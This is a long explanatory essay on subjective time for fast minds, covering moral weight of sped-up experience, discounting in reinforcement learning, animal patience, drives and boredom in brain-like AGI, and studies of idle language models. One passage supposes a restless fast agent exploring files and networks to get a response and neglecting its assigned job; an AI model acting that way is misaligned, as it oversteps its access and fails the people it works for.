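In *The Subjective Experience of Time*, Jason Schukraft (2020) of Rethink Priorities studied how animals experience time, to help decide how much moral weight to give different species. Evidence from their nervous systems, senses and behaviour suggested to him that songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as humans. He argues by analogy with intensity that this matters morally. If the same electric shock hurts one person more than another, what matters is how much it hurts, not the voltage. Schukraft sees no reason to treat duration differently, so he measures an experience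 by its felt intensity multiplied by its felt duration. Felt duration here means how long the experience feels as it happens, not how long the animal later estimates it lasted, because a stubbed toe hurts just as much if the pain is forgotten at once.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks the analogy fails. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, he uses the example of touching a hot stove. We care about the intensity of the pain, not the temperature of the stove. The matching claim about time is that we care how long the pain lasts, which an ordinary clock can measure, and not how long the hand was on the stove.

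In his longer paper, *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen asks what "felt duration" could be. One theory is that events seem slow when our thoughts run fast compared with them. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. Mogensen finds the theory attractive but sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because the sufferer's other thoughts move quickly during it.

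On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and time seems slower when there are more frames per second. More frames could make a pain worse if there are unconscious gaps between them for the extra frames to fill. But then the pain is worse because it takes up more clock time, and there is a ceiling. If a frame normally lasts x milliseconds and a gap y, closing all the gaps multiplies the pain by

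1 + y/x

With frames and gaps of equal length, even a million-fold speed-up could only double it.

Many people find a thought experiment about simulation more convincing than any theory. Suppose a computer replays all the brain activity of a woman's life, once in under an hour and once over several decades. The two replays feel the same from inside, so it seems they must be equally good or bad for her. Mogensen replies that two experiences can be impossible to tell apart and still differ in value. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for either one second or two. The mind could never tell which case it was in, yet two seconds of pain is worse than one.

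This is a good answer to the argument from how things feel, but it doesn't refute Bostrom's argument. If the mind runs at the same speed in both cases, the longer pain takes twice as many steps, so counting steps also makes it twice as bad. Mogensen replies that abstract models of computation leave out time, which a full account of consciousness must include. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a step contains more pain if it takes longer.

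A commenter on Mogensen's post points out that raising a processor's clock speed shortens the waits between steps but doesn't make signals travel faster. If the upload feels nothing during those waits, the fast and slow runs contain the same amount of pain, even when measured in clock time. The disagreement is then only about speed-ups that shorten the steps themselves.

Kalish (2024), in *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with the conclusion of the usual case for subjective time but finds the argument hasty. Schukraft's analogy doesn't explain what subjective time is, ignores the idea that clock time measures how much of an experience there is, and seems to matter only to people who think wellbeing consists of pleasure and pain. Kalish also finds Mogensen's dismissal hasty, because when we imagine faster thoughts, we picture a racing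 mind rather than everything in the mind speeding up together, which would make the world seem to go into slow motion.

Kalish's own proposal starts from the idea that wellbeing matters because it is good or bad *for someone*. If E(t) is how good or bad an experience is at time t, the usual way to add it up over clock time is

∫ E(t) dt

Kalish would instead add it up over the progress of the mind that has the experience:

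∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

Here T′(t) is the rate at which that mind's thinking advances, which is k for a steady speed-up. For the upload that spends 35 hours in prison, the first formula gives 35 hours of punishment and the second gives four years. Kalish reports Mogensen's main worry about this, that we may be our feelings as much as our thoughts, and admits that the answer still seems incomplete. But Kalish can't accept half a second of agony that feels like a million years in place of one ordinary second of agony.

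Schukraft put the chance of morally relevant differences in subjective time between species at about 70%. Mogensen puts it at 10 to 30%, because he doubts that such differences matter morally, not because he is more doubtful that they exist. Those figures are about animals, but suppose a judge gives a 20% chance to the view that subjective duration is what counts for an upload. Weighting each view by its probability, four calendar years at k = 1,000 is as bad as

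0.2 × 4,000 + 0.8 × 4 ≈ 803 years

of ordinary prison, and four subjective years is as bad as about ten months. Philosophers disagree about whether moral views can be averaged like this. But four years at human speed comes to four years on either view, so even a judge who mostly agrees with Mogensen has a strong reason to slow the prisoner down before locking the door.

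## A reward-driven learner put on a faster clock

An emulation inherits its patience from the person it copies, but the designers of a brain-like AGI would have to build patience in, partly by choosing a number called the *discount factor*, written γ (gamma). Such a system would use *reinforcement learning*, a family of algorithms in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. To compare a small reward now with a larger one later, the program usually multiplies the future reward by γ once for every step of delay, where a step is one round of observing, acting and receiving a reward.

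With γ = 0.99, a reward loses 1% of its value for each step of delay, and it loses half its value after

ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 steps

The formula measures delay in steps, not seconds. A robot that takes 10 steps per second gives half weight to a reward 6.9 seconds away. If the same program runs at 10,000 steps per second (k = 1,000), it gives half weight to a reward only 6.9 milliseconds away, so it would have no reason to set off for a charger ten seconds away.

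### Keeping the same horizon on the clock

Suppose the designers want the fast robot to look as far ahead in seconds as the slow one. The fast robot takes k steps in the time the slow one takes a single step, so k new steps together must discount as much as one old step did. If γ′ is the new discount factor,

(γ′)^k = γ, so γ′ = γ^(1/k)

For k = 1,000, the corrected discount factor is 0.99^(1/1,000), or about 0.99999. A reward now loses half its value after about 69,000 steps, which take 6.9 seconds at the higher speed, so the correction changes the learner's patience from rescaled to anchored.

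The designers also have to correct the rewards. A robot that earns one point per step for staying upright would earn 1,000 times as many points per second at the higher speed, so they have to divide that reward by k.

Both corrections assume that the speed is known and constant. Nguyen (2026), in *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow*, uses a more flexible version, which calculates the discount for each step from the time that has passed:

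γ_step = e^(−βu)

Here u is the length of the step in seconds and β is the discount rate per second, about 0.1 for this robot. A step of a tenth of a second gives a discount factor of 0.99, a tenth of a millisecond gives 0.99999, and a ten-second wait gives 0.37. The robot's patience, measured in seconds, therefore stays the same even if its hardware speeds up and slows down during the day.

### Why single actions stop mattering

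Correcting γ leaves a second problem with how the learner chooses between actions. A common method, Q-learning, estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a once in situation s and acts well afterwards. The agent then picks the action with the highest Q. A related number, V(s), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from situation s if it carries on with its usual behaviour.

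A self-driving car in a situation worth 100 points might lose 5 points for every second it brakes instead of steering. At 10 steps per second, one wrong action loses half a point. At 10,000 steps per second, it loses 0.0005 points, because the car can correct itself a tenth of a millisecond later. A neural network whose estimates are off by 0.1 points can usually find the better action at the slower rate, but at the faster rate its error is 200 times the difference it needs to detect.

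Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved that this happens in general when the world changes smoothly. For a step of length δt and a reward of r per unit of time,

Q(s, a) = r·δt + γ^δt × V(s′)

where s′ is the situation after the step. As δt shrinks, the first term goes to zero, γ^δt goes to 1, and s′ becomes almost the same as s. So Q(s, a) approaches V(s) for every action, and the differences between actions shrink in proportion to δt. In the limit, Q gives no information about which action is better. The formula already includes the corrected discount factor, so a learner can have exactly the right patience and still be unable to tell what to do.

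The proof assumes that value changes gradually from one situation to the next. Where it changes abruptly, as at the edge of a cliff, a single short action can still matter a great deal.

Randomness makes learning harder still. Nguyen points out that over a short step of length u, the predictable part of a change is proportional to u, while the random part is proportional to √u. Making steps 1,000 times shorter therefore shrinks the predictable part by a factor of 1,000 but the random part by a factor of only about 32. The learner also gets 1,000 times as many steps per second, and averaging over them reduces the noise by a factor of about 32, so at best it learns as much per second about the effects of its actions as it did before, using 1,000 times the computation. Thinking faster can help it make better use of the evidence but doesn't make the evidence arrive any sooner.

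### Tests on simulated robots

Tallec and colleagues built on a remedy that the computer scientist Leemon Baird proposed in the 1990s. Instead of learning Q directly, their program learns V and a separate *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse an action is per unit of time:

A(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / δt

For the car, the advantage of braking is −5 points per second at either speed, so it doesn't vanish when the steps get shorter.

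Several other parts of the learner also contain hidden lengths of time. One is exploration, the occasional random actions through which the learner discovers better ones. If it makes a new random choice 10,000 times a second, the choices cancel out and the robot only trembles, so it has to keep each random variation long enough to see the result. Another is the memory of past experience that the program learns from. If the memory holds a fixed number of steps, it covers less clock time as the steps get shorter.

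| Part of the learner | If left unchanged at k = 1,000 | To keep its effect in clock time |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | Looks 1,000 times less far ahead | Use γ^(1/k) |
| Reward for continuing activities | Pays 1,000 times as much per second | Divide by k |
| Comparison of actions | Differences shrink about 1,000-fold | Learn advantages per unit of time |
| Random exploration | Random actions cancel out | Let each variation last a set time |
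| Learning rate | Learned values can grow out of control | Usually divide by k |
| Memory of past steps | Covers a thousandth of the time | Store 1,000 times as many steps |

The resulting program, Deep Advantage Updating, includes all these changes except the last. It keeps its memory at a fixed size because a larger one would need too much storage.

They compared it with two standard methods, DQN and DDPG, on simulated control tasks such as swinging up a pendulum and walking on two or four legs. They gave the standard methods the corrected discount factor too, and measured progress by how much simulated time each program had spent in its environment. As steps got shorter, DDPG got worse at controlling two simulated animals, Ant and Half-Cheetah, and its results on the pendulum became more erratic. The new program worked well across different step lengths on the pendulum, the two-legged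 walker and Ant. On Half-Cheetah its results still depended on step length, perhaps because Half-Cheetah can get stuck in bad behaviors, such as walking on its head, that produce sudden jumps in value. The results for balancing a pole on a cart were too noisy to interpret.

These are averages over only five runs, on tasks far simpler than anything an AGI would do. Tallec and colleagues also left out another family of algorithms, including the widely used PPO, which they thought might cope with short steps if set up correctly. So the results show that some popular methods break down with short steps even when γ is corrected, but not that fast reinforcement learners in general must fail.

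### Later repairs

*Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) studies learners that predict the whole range of possible rewards as well as the average. For these learners, too, the differences between actions vanish as steps shorten. Differences in the average shrink in proportion to the step length, but differences in the spread shrink only with its square root. Dividing by the step length, as the advantage does, therefore keeps the differences in the average from vanishing but makes the differences in the spread grow without limit.

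Wiltzer and colleagues tried dividing by the square root instead. This keeps the spread stable, while the averages still shrink, but more slowly. In simulated option trading based on data from ten stocks, this version did best at all but the two lowest decision frequencies. The methods that estimated the advantage were less reliable.

Nguyen's program alternates between learning the value of situations and learning the advantage of actions. Earlier methods for continuous time learned both at once, and they did worse than ordinary methods even when the steps varied in length, which should have suited them. The new program beat both kinds on simulated control tasks. On a trading task with real data, it made a 21% profit in one quarter, nearly twice as much as the next best method.

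The standard proof that Q-learning learns requires γ to be below 1, so that each round of updates multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. The guaranteed reduction in error is 1% per round at γ = 0.99, but only 0.001% at γ = 0.99999. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) gives guarantees that don't weaken in this way, for worlds that change smoothly apart from a certain kind of random noise.

Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026), in *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*, set an upper limit on how much reward a learner loses through inexperience. An earlier limit grew with the fourth power of the number of steps, so 1,000 times as many steps made it a trillion times larger. The new limit depends on how long the task lasts, regardless of how finely the designers divide it into steps. However, it applies only under fairly strict conditions and grows exponentially with the task's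 duration, and the computing needed can still increase as steps get shorter.

Another, simpler way around the problem is action repetition, in which the learner holds each action for several steps. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025) mentions it as one way to steady training. A fast AGI could think 10,000 times a second but commit to each movement for a tenth of a second, and plan in the meantime. Each choice would then matter as much as it does for a slow learner. The AGI would react more slowly, but that seems a minor drawback for a machine that mostly deals with people and ordinary objects.

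### Discount rates in dopamine neurons

Brains seem to use something close to these algorithms. Many dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it now expects or receives. Many reinforcement learners use the same signal to update their estimates. If the brain had a single γ, all these neurons should discount delayed rewards at about the same rate.

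Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found that individual neurons in mice discount delayed rewards at different rates. They taught mice that each of four smells meant a drop of water after a particular delay, from 0.6 to 9.4 seconds, and recorded how strongly single neurons responded to each smell. Some neurons responded strongly only to the smell with the shortest delay, while others responded gradually less as the delay got longer. Across the 50 neurons they analysed, the average discount factor was 0.56 per second, which halves a reward's value every 1.2 seconds. Discount factors one standard deviation either side of the average give halving times of 0.7 and 2.7 seconds.

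The researchers also recorded 43 of the neurons in a second task, in which the mice moved down a virtual corridor towards a reward. Neurons with a high discount factor in one task tended to have a high one in the other (correlation 0.45), so discounting seems to be partly a fixed property of each cell. Masset told Harvard's molecular and cellular biology department that researchers had previously taken this variation between neurons for noise.

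This variety of discount rates may explain why people and animals usually discount *hyperbolically*, with each extra second of delay removing a smaller percentage of a reward's remaining value. A single γ produces *exponential* discounting, where the percentage stays the same. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, showed that a collection of exponential discounters with different rates can behave like a hyperbolic one. For example, suppose one neuron halves a reward's value every second, another halves it every ten seconds, and the two values are averaged. The first second of delay removes 28% of the average, but the eleventh removes only 7% of what remains, because nearly all of that comes from the slower neuron.

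This matters a lot for a brain running at higher speed. With rescaled exponential discounting, as in the emulation examples, money due in a calendar year is worth almost nothing at k = 1,000. Suppose someone instead discounts hyperbolically and values $1,000 due in a year at $500 today. A simple hyperbolic discounter divides the amount by 1 + t, with t in years, so after rescaling the $1,000 is worth

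$1,000 / (1 + 1,000) ≈ $1

The fast hyperbolic discounter is very impatient but still gives some weight to the distant future. The earlier calculations for emulations used exponential discounting, so they probably underestimate how much a copied human would care about rewards many subjective years away.

### Would a faster brain discount faster?

Some evidence suggests what would happen if a brain sped up, though none of these experiments sped one up. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* traces the discount factor, γ, to how dopamine neurons respond to a signal from another group of cells. The ratio between the sizes of the response's positive and negative phases determines γ. If everything in the circuit ran 1,000 times faster, both phases would shorten by the same factor and their ratio would stay the same. The circuit would then have the same γ for a step one-thousandth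 as long, like the robot whose designers forgot to correct γ.

*Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in the parts of the rat striatum (a region involved in learning from reward) where dopamine levels fluctuate faster, dopamine signals depend less on older rewards and discount future ones more steeply. This supports rescaling, although the regions differ in other ways too and the experimenters did not change the speed of any of them.

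Masset and colleagues used the mice's licking before the water arrived as a measure of impatience, and found that it didn't correlate with the neurons' discount rates. They also don't know how the brain combines neurons with different rates to make a particular decision. Even if a speed-up rescaled every neuron's discounting, the animal's choices might change in some other way.

Human impatience also depends on how long a delay seems. The psychologist Gal Zauberman and his colleagues have argued that people discount at a fairly steady rate over perceived time, but that long delays seem shorter than they are. A year, for instance, doesn't feel four times as long as three months. If perceived time grows with the logarithm of calendar time, a steady discount rate over perceived time produces a roughly hyperbolic curve over calendar time.

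This suggests that human impatience depends on how long a delay seems. But people estimate a future delay in a few seconds, and their estimate needn't match how much thinking they will do while they wait. A person whose thinking had just been sped up might judge "one year" exactly as before, and would probably revise that judgment only after living through a few very long days.

### Patience across species

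Comparing species that differ in body size, lifespan and metabolic rate might show whether patience follows an animal's pace of life. *Evolutionary pressures on primate intertemporal choice* (Stevens, 2014) collected experiments on 13 primate species. In most of the experiments, the animal chose between two pieces of food now and six pieces later, and the experimenters adjusted the delay until it chose both equally often. Larger species waited longer. A combined score for body mass, brain size, lifespan and home range size accounted for about 72% of the variation in waiting times. Relative brain size and social group size didn't predict waiting times.

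| Species | Wait for three times as much food | Maximum lifespan | Body mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-top tamarin | 8 seconds | 26 years | 0.4 kg |
| Common marmoset | 14 seconds | 23 years | 0.3 kg |
| Black-handed spider monkey | 76 seconds | 48 years | 7 kg |
| Lowland gorilla | 44 seconds | 54 years | 145 kg |
| Chimpanzee | 123 seconds | 59 years | 39 kg |

The figures come from the data Stevens (2014) published with the study in *Electronic Supplementary Materials*. The waiting times aren't proportional to lifespan. Chimpanzees live a little over twice as long as tamarins, so if they were proportional, chimpanzees would wait about 18 seconds, but they wait 123. Stevens also doubts that lifespan explains the pattern, because the animals wait for seconds and live for decades.

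He finds metabolism more plausible, since an animal that burns energy faster needs its next meal sooner, but lacked the data to test this. A rough calculation suggests that metabolism doesn't fully explain the difference either. By a common rule of thumb, energy use per gram falls with the fourth root of body mass. A chimpanzee weighs about 100 times as much as a tamarin, so its metabolism should be about three times slower, which would predict a wait of 25 seconds.

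How a species finds food also seems to affect its patience. Marmosets gnaw holes in trees and wait for sap, while tamarins snatch insects, and marmosets wait nearly twice as long in the experiments despite being slightly smaller. Chimpanzees hunt monkeys, which takes 21 minutes on average, and they wait longer than the closely related bonobos, which hunt much less. This kind of patience is partly an adaptation to how quickly food becomes available, so it would be partly anchored to the pace of the outside world from the start.

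The experiments may not measure patience very well, though. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, gave four rhesus monkeys both a standard choice task and a computer game in which they decided when to leave one food patch for another. The monkeys were much more patient in the game, and their impatience in the choice task didn't predict how they played. If an animal's patience can vary this much between tasks, how long it waits in one of them is weak evidence of its general attitude to the future.

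Humans are the hardest case for theories that tie patience to brain speed. According to *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, people will sometimes wait 25 years for a large sum of hypothetical money. That is over six million times as long as a chimpanzee waits for food, but human neurons are not six million times slower. The comparison is imperfect because hypothetical money isn't food, but most of the difference must come from what people can understand and plan for. An AGI with a good model of the world could be patient for the same reason, even if its basic learning signals covered only a few seconds.

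### Innate drives and learned plans

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, divides the brain into two parts. A *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, starts with little knowledge and builds plans, habits and a model of the world. A *steering subsystem*, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity and the desire for approval. The learning subsystem learns what to pursue from the rewards that the steering subsystem supplies. In a brain-like AGI, training would produce the contents of the learning subsystem, and programmers would write the steering subsystem.

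A speed-up can change an agent's priorities even if nobody edits its drives, because the agent can satisfy curiosity by thinking alone but depends on other people for approval. Suppose an agent at human speed has ten interesting ideas and receives five friendly replies per hour, each equally rewarding. At k = 1,000 it could have 10,000 ideas per hour, but it would still get five replies. The ratio of rewards rises from 2:1 to 2,000:1, so the agent would learn to care mostly about its own ideas. Boredom or a shortage of new ideas might limit this shift, but its direction is clear. Correcting γ doesn't help, because the imbalance comes from how often the rewards arrive.

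Delay adds to the imbalance. Suppose the human-speed agent values praise tomorrow half as much as praise now. Praise that arrives after ten minutes keeps over 99% of its value. If the agent's discounting is rescaled at k = 1,000, half the value is gone after 86 seconds, and the same praise keeps less than 1%. Hyperbolic discounting would leave about 13%. Since people can't reply any faster, an agent meant to care what they think would learn mainly from other things.

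### Three designs

The first option is to speed up everything together, as a faster computer does for an emulation. This would rescale the agent's patience, how quickly its drives build up, and how long it sticks with a new approach. It works well if the agent's surroundings speed up too, as they do in Hanson's virtual offices, because the agent then takes as many steps between events as before and its actions still have noticeable effects. In the human world, the same agent would face all the problems of short steps and slow replies, and it would be far too impatient to work well with humans.

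Alternatively, the designers could speed up the learning subsystem and tie the drives to outside events. A low battery would trigger hunger, a damaged sensor would trigger pain, and a person's reaction would provide approval. These drives would be anchored, which suits hunger because the battery runs down at the same rate however fast the agent thinks. But drives that thinking can satisfy would still speed up with the agent and could crowd out the others. If the per-step discount factor also stayed the same, the agent would have anchored needs and rescaled patience. It might ignore a falling battery until the last moment, because running out would seem too many steps away to matter.

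Third, the designers could choose each time constant according to its purpose. They could discount outside rewards by measured clock time, as Nguyen's program does, and cap the agent's hourly reward for curiosity. The agent could also use several discount rates at once, as mouse brains seem to, with high rates for catching a falling cup and low ones for working with people.

| Value or drive | Everything sped up | Fast thinking, drives tied to events | Constants chosen by designers |
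|---|---|---|---|
| Patience for outside rewards | Rescaled; distorted among humans | Distorted unless γ is corrected | Anchored |
| Need to recharge | Rescaled; distorted if the battery isn't faster too | Anchored | Anchored |
| Desire for human approval | Rescaled; distorted among humans | Anchored in the drive, distorted in what the agent learns | Anchored, with curiosity capped |
| Curiosity and boredom | Rescaled | Rescaled, and may crowd out other drives | Either, depending on purpose |
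| Time spent trying something new | Rescaled; distorted if the world responds slowly | Same as when everything speeds up | Anchored to how fast results appear |

The third design is the best of these for an agent that works with people, but it depends on the designers finding every constant that matters. Even Tallec and colleagues' small program had at least five, and they left one uncorrected. A brain-like AGI would have many more, including how quickly memories fade and how long a disappointment keeps affecting its choices. Any constant the designers overlook would probably stay fixed as a number of steps, so it would be rescaled in real time by default.

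Choosing the constants also doesn't settle how patient the finished agent will be. They govern how it learns, and the example of people who wait 25 years suggests that learned plans can reach much further than the signals that trained them. An agent could also learn to be impatient. Even with perfectly anchored discounting, it might learn from experience that people usually approve its requests, and conclude that waiting ten minutes for an answer, which is a week of its own thinking, is a waste of time.

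## Boredom in a mind that lives centuries in months

A patient agent can still get bored, because patience concerns a reward that hasn't arrived, while boredom concerns what the agent is doing as it waits. A fast mind in the human world has a lot of waiting to do. The best-known essay on boredom in a very long life is *The Makropulos Case* (1973), by the philosopher Bernard Williams. His example comes from a play by Karel Čapek, in which a physician to a sixteenth-century emperor tries an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. She is now 342, having been 42 for 300 years. Everything has become tedious to her, and she refuses another dose and dies.

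At a speedup of k = 1,000, an emulation would do 300 years of thinking in about 110 days. If Elina Makropulos's boredom came simply from how much she had experienced, an emulation could be as bored as she was by the end of that time.

### Can one character run out of interests?

Williams starts from the desires that give people a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. He calls these *categorical desires* because, unlike the wish for a warm bed, they don't depend on assuming that the person will be alive anyway. He thinks an endless life is worth hoping for only if people would remain themselves and that life would still connect with what they want now.

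Elina meets the first condition, but her character stays fixed. Only certain kinds of things can matter to someone with that character, and after 300 years they have all happened to her. Someone whose character kept changing could keep finding new interests, but might fail the second condition, because the later person may want nothing that the earlier one stayed alive for.

John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. Some pleasures are *self-exhausting*. A person who climbs a mountain to prove they can do it may not want to climb it again. Other pleasures are repeatable, and *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) gives good food, beautiful music, great art and sex as examples. Repeatable pleasures go stale if someone repeats them mechanically, so they need to be suitably spaced over time, according to a summary of Fischer's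 argument by Against Professional Philosophy (2020).

For a fast mind, Fischer's reply depends on whether the spacing between pleasures is measured in subjective or calendar time. Suppose someone enjoys strawberries most when they eat them every six months. If the pleasure recovers because the memory fades, a copy of that person running at k = 1,000 is ready for simulated strawberries every 4.4 calendar hours, and a computer can supply them that often. But if the person also likes to see an old friend every six months, and the friend keeps to the calendar, the copy would wait 500 subjective years between visits. Repeatable pleasures that depend on people living at normal speed would come far too rarely to prevent boredom in a fast mind.

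Other replies to Williams work better for fast minds. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works and may never finish. At k = 1,000, she'd do best in mathematics, because a physicist has to wait for experiments. Another suggestion is that people could recycle their desires by forgetting they had satisfied them. An emulation might do this deliberately by deleting its memory of a favourite novel, though deleting enough memories would raise Williams's worry about whether it was still the same person.

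The philosopher A. G. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's view. Some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to believe they are one of them. Emulation would let a person test this by running a copy for 110 days and asking it how 300 years had been. The experiment would be cruel if the answer was bad, because the copy would have had to live through those years. It would also be a harsher test than Elina's life, because the copy would have less than four months of news to think about in 300 years, while she had three centuries of wars, music and new acquaintances.

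### What boredom does

Psychologists mostly treat boredom as useful. John Eastwood and colleagues (2012) define it as wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity. Robert Kurzban and colleagues (2013) explain mental effort and related feelings by opportunity cost, meaning that a task feels worse when the mind could be doing something more valuable. A commenter on the forum post *In Praise of Boredom* expressed the same idea as a "chorus of brain agents" complaining that the current activity hasn't lately served their goals.

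Boredom can be a strong signal. Timothy Wilson and colleagues (2014) left people alone in a bare room for 15 minutes with nothing but their thoughts and a button that gave an electric shock. Twelve of 18 men and 6 of 24 women shocked themselves at least once, although all of them had said earlier that they would pay to avoid it. For a copied human running 1,000 times faster than a biological one (k = 1,000), those 15 minutes would pass in 0.9 seconds of clock time.

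Learning algorithms face the same problem of when to stop doing one thing and try another. A common solution is to choose the option with the highest value of

estimated reward + c/√n

where n is the number of times the program has tried that option and c sets how much it explores. An option that it has tried 100 times gets only a tenth of the bonus of one it has tried once, so the program keeps returning to options it knows little about. Other programs give a reward for surprise. These can get stuck in front of a screen of random static, which stays surprising forever, and one remedy is to reward learning instead of surprise.

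Both kinds of signal count steps or lessons, so they speed up with the agent. That is the right way to measure time when a mind is dividing up its own attention. An hour's worth of thinking that leads nowhere is a good reason to try another approach, whether it takes 60 minutes or 3.6 seconds.

Boredom misleads the agent when it is judging something slow. An agent at k = 1,000 might check for a colleague's reply once per subjective hour. If the reply takes an hour on the wall clock, the agent finds an empty inbox 1,000 times. The bonus for checking has by then shrunk to about a thirtieth, and the estimated reward has fallen too, so the agent learns that the inbox is not worth checking. A person who checked once an hour would have had the reply on the first or second look. The agent's error is to count its checks instead of measuring how long the colleague has had to answer.

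### Where novelty comes from at high speed

| Source of novelty | Wall-clock interval | Interval for a mind at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A novel from an author who writes one every two years | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| An episode of a weekly series | 1 week | 19 years |
| The daily news | 1 day | 2.7 years |
| A colleague's answer | 10 minutes | 1 week |
| The mind's own ideas, one per subjective hour | 3.6 seconds | 1 hour |
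| An answer from a distant computer | 0.05 seconds | 50 seconds |

Old books and films would help, because a fast mind can go through them as quickly as it can think. At 100 books per subjective year, it would read 30,000 in Elina's 300 years, a small part of what humans have written. For a long time, it would lack new events and company more than things to read.

The agent's attention would therefore shift away from people, as with the sped-up learner whose own ideas came to outweigh friendly replies. Boredom would worsen this shift by pushing the agent away from the slower activity.

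An emulation that gets bored in the week between a question and its answer could slow down or pause. If it has to stay alert, it could work on another problem, write fiction, or simulate the colleague and guess the reply. Most of this is harmless, and some of it is useful. The most likely problem is that the agent will neglect the original job, because by the time the answer comes it has spent a week on something it finds more absorbing and may have little interest left in going back.

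The last row of the table points to a more serious risk. Computers, unlike people, respond fast enough to hold such a mind's attention. A restless agent that wanted a response could get one within a subjective minute by exploring files and networks. Wilson's volunteers pressed the button because nothing else in the room did anything. Designers who give a fast agent human-style boredom should therefore also give it plenty of safe things to do, or a way to skip the wait.

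### Would an efficient optimizer get bored?

Designers could also leave boredom out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *In Praise of Boredom*, argues that humans want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake, and that a mind with other goals need not want it at all. In his view, nobody should get bored with breathing, or with changing their beliefs when the evidence changes. We should get bored with activities between those two extremes, such as playing the same level of a video game forever, even if the colour of the pixels changes. Roughly, something is new if we can still learn something from it.

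He contrasts this with a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would also explore to find better methods, but as the improvements got smaller, it would search less and repeat the best known method more. Humans evolved boredom because it made them explore, and now they value novelty itself.

A small calculation supports him. Suppose an agent has T rounds. In each round it can test a new method, whose quality is a random number between 0 and 1, or use the best method it has found, which produces that much output. If it tests n methods first, the best of them has an average quality of n/(n + 1), so its expected output is

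(T − n) × n/(n + 1)

This is highest when n = √(T + 1) − 1. With 100 rounds, the agent should test about 9 methods and then repeat the best one 91 times. If it can test and use methods entirely by computing, an agent that thinks 1,000 times faster has 100,000 rounds before the same deadline. It should test about 315 methods and then repeat the best one more than 99,000 times. The share of rounds spent testing new methods falls from 9% to 0.3%. Unlike Elina, whose boredom grew with the length of her life, this agent should spend a smaller share of its time on novelty the longer it has.

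Yudkowsky's claim holds if "boredom" means the human preference for continuing novelty, but not if it means any signal to stop an unproductive search. Any good optimizer needs such a signal, which serves the same function as boredom. In a changing world the agent would keep needing it, because old methods stop working and it has to search again. But external changes happen in wall-clock time, so a faster agent goes through more rounds between them. If the best method goes out of date once per 100 rounds at human speed, the fast agent has 100,000 rounds between changes and still spends only 0.3% of them exploring. The calculation gives it no reason to prefer variety once it knows what works best.

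It is less clear how widely humans share this preference. The first commenter on the post asked whether this was only Yudkowsky's own idea of boredom, since plenty of people happily win in the same way year after year. Another pointed to people who still enjoy the racing game Mario Kart after playing it thousands of times. Others replied that such lives are more varied than they look from outside. If people do differ this much, Elina's fate may reflect her own temperament as much as the effects of a long life, and an employer choosing whom to emulate could look for people who enjoy repetition.

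### Language models with nothing to do

A language model that is suspended between turns can't get bored while it waits. Researchers have therefore studied what happens when a program keeps giving a model turns but no particular task.

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models access to the working files of four fictional public services, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing. In 1,800 of the runs, the instructions were no more specific than "Do what you want." Each model had up to 50 turns, and the files changed only if the model changed them. A very fast mind would be in a similar position, because the outside world would barely change while it thought.

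In 80.3% of these open-ended runs, the model wrote nothing and carried on until it ran out of turns or time. It could have ended the run at any point, but it read a reasonable number of files and then stopped without writing anything in only 2.7% of runs. Across all 2,400 runs, including those with a set task, the model spent 27.3% of its turns re-reading files. In one typical run, a small Llama model spent 36 of its 50 turns listing the contents of folders.

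A person in that office would have gone home or looked for something else to do, such as finishing the incomplete reviews or filling the gaps in the data. The result is fair evidence that these models had no working counterpart to boredom in this setting, meaning no signal that grew with repetition and led them to do something else. It is weaker evidence about models in general, because several of the ten were small and none was among the best of 2026. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the stronger ones, typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the model also said it needed an instruction, so some of the re-reading may have filled turns until someone gave one.

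In the best-known experiment of this kind, Anthropic connected two copies of one model and let them talk. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), its report on testing that model, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns with openings such as "You have complete freedom". Nearly all quickly turned to consciousness, then to mutual thanks, and then to cosmic unity, Sanskrit, emoji and empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called the end point a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to settle into from many starting points.

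This apparent opposite of boredom has a simpler explanation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares it to an AI copying a picture repeatedly until a slight tendency becomes a caricature. If each reply is 10% more rapturous than the last, the thirtieth is about 17 times as rapturous as the start, without any decision to change the subject. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the bliss began. At 10% per reply, the intensity would only have doubled by then.

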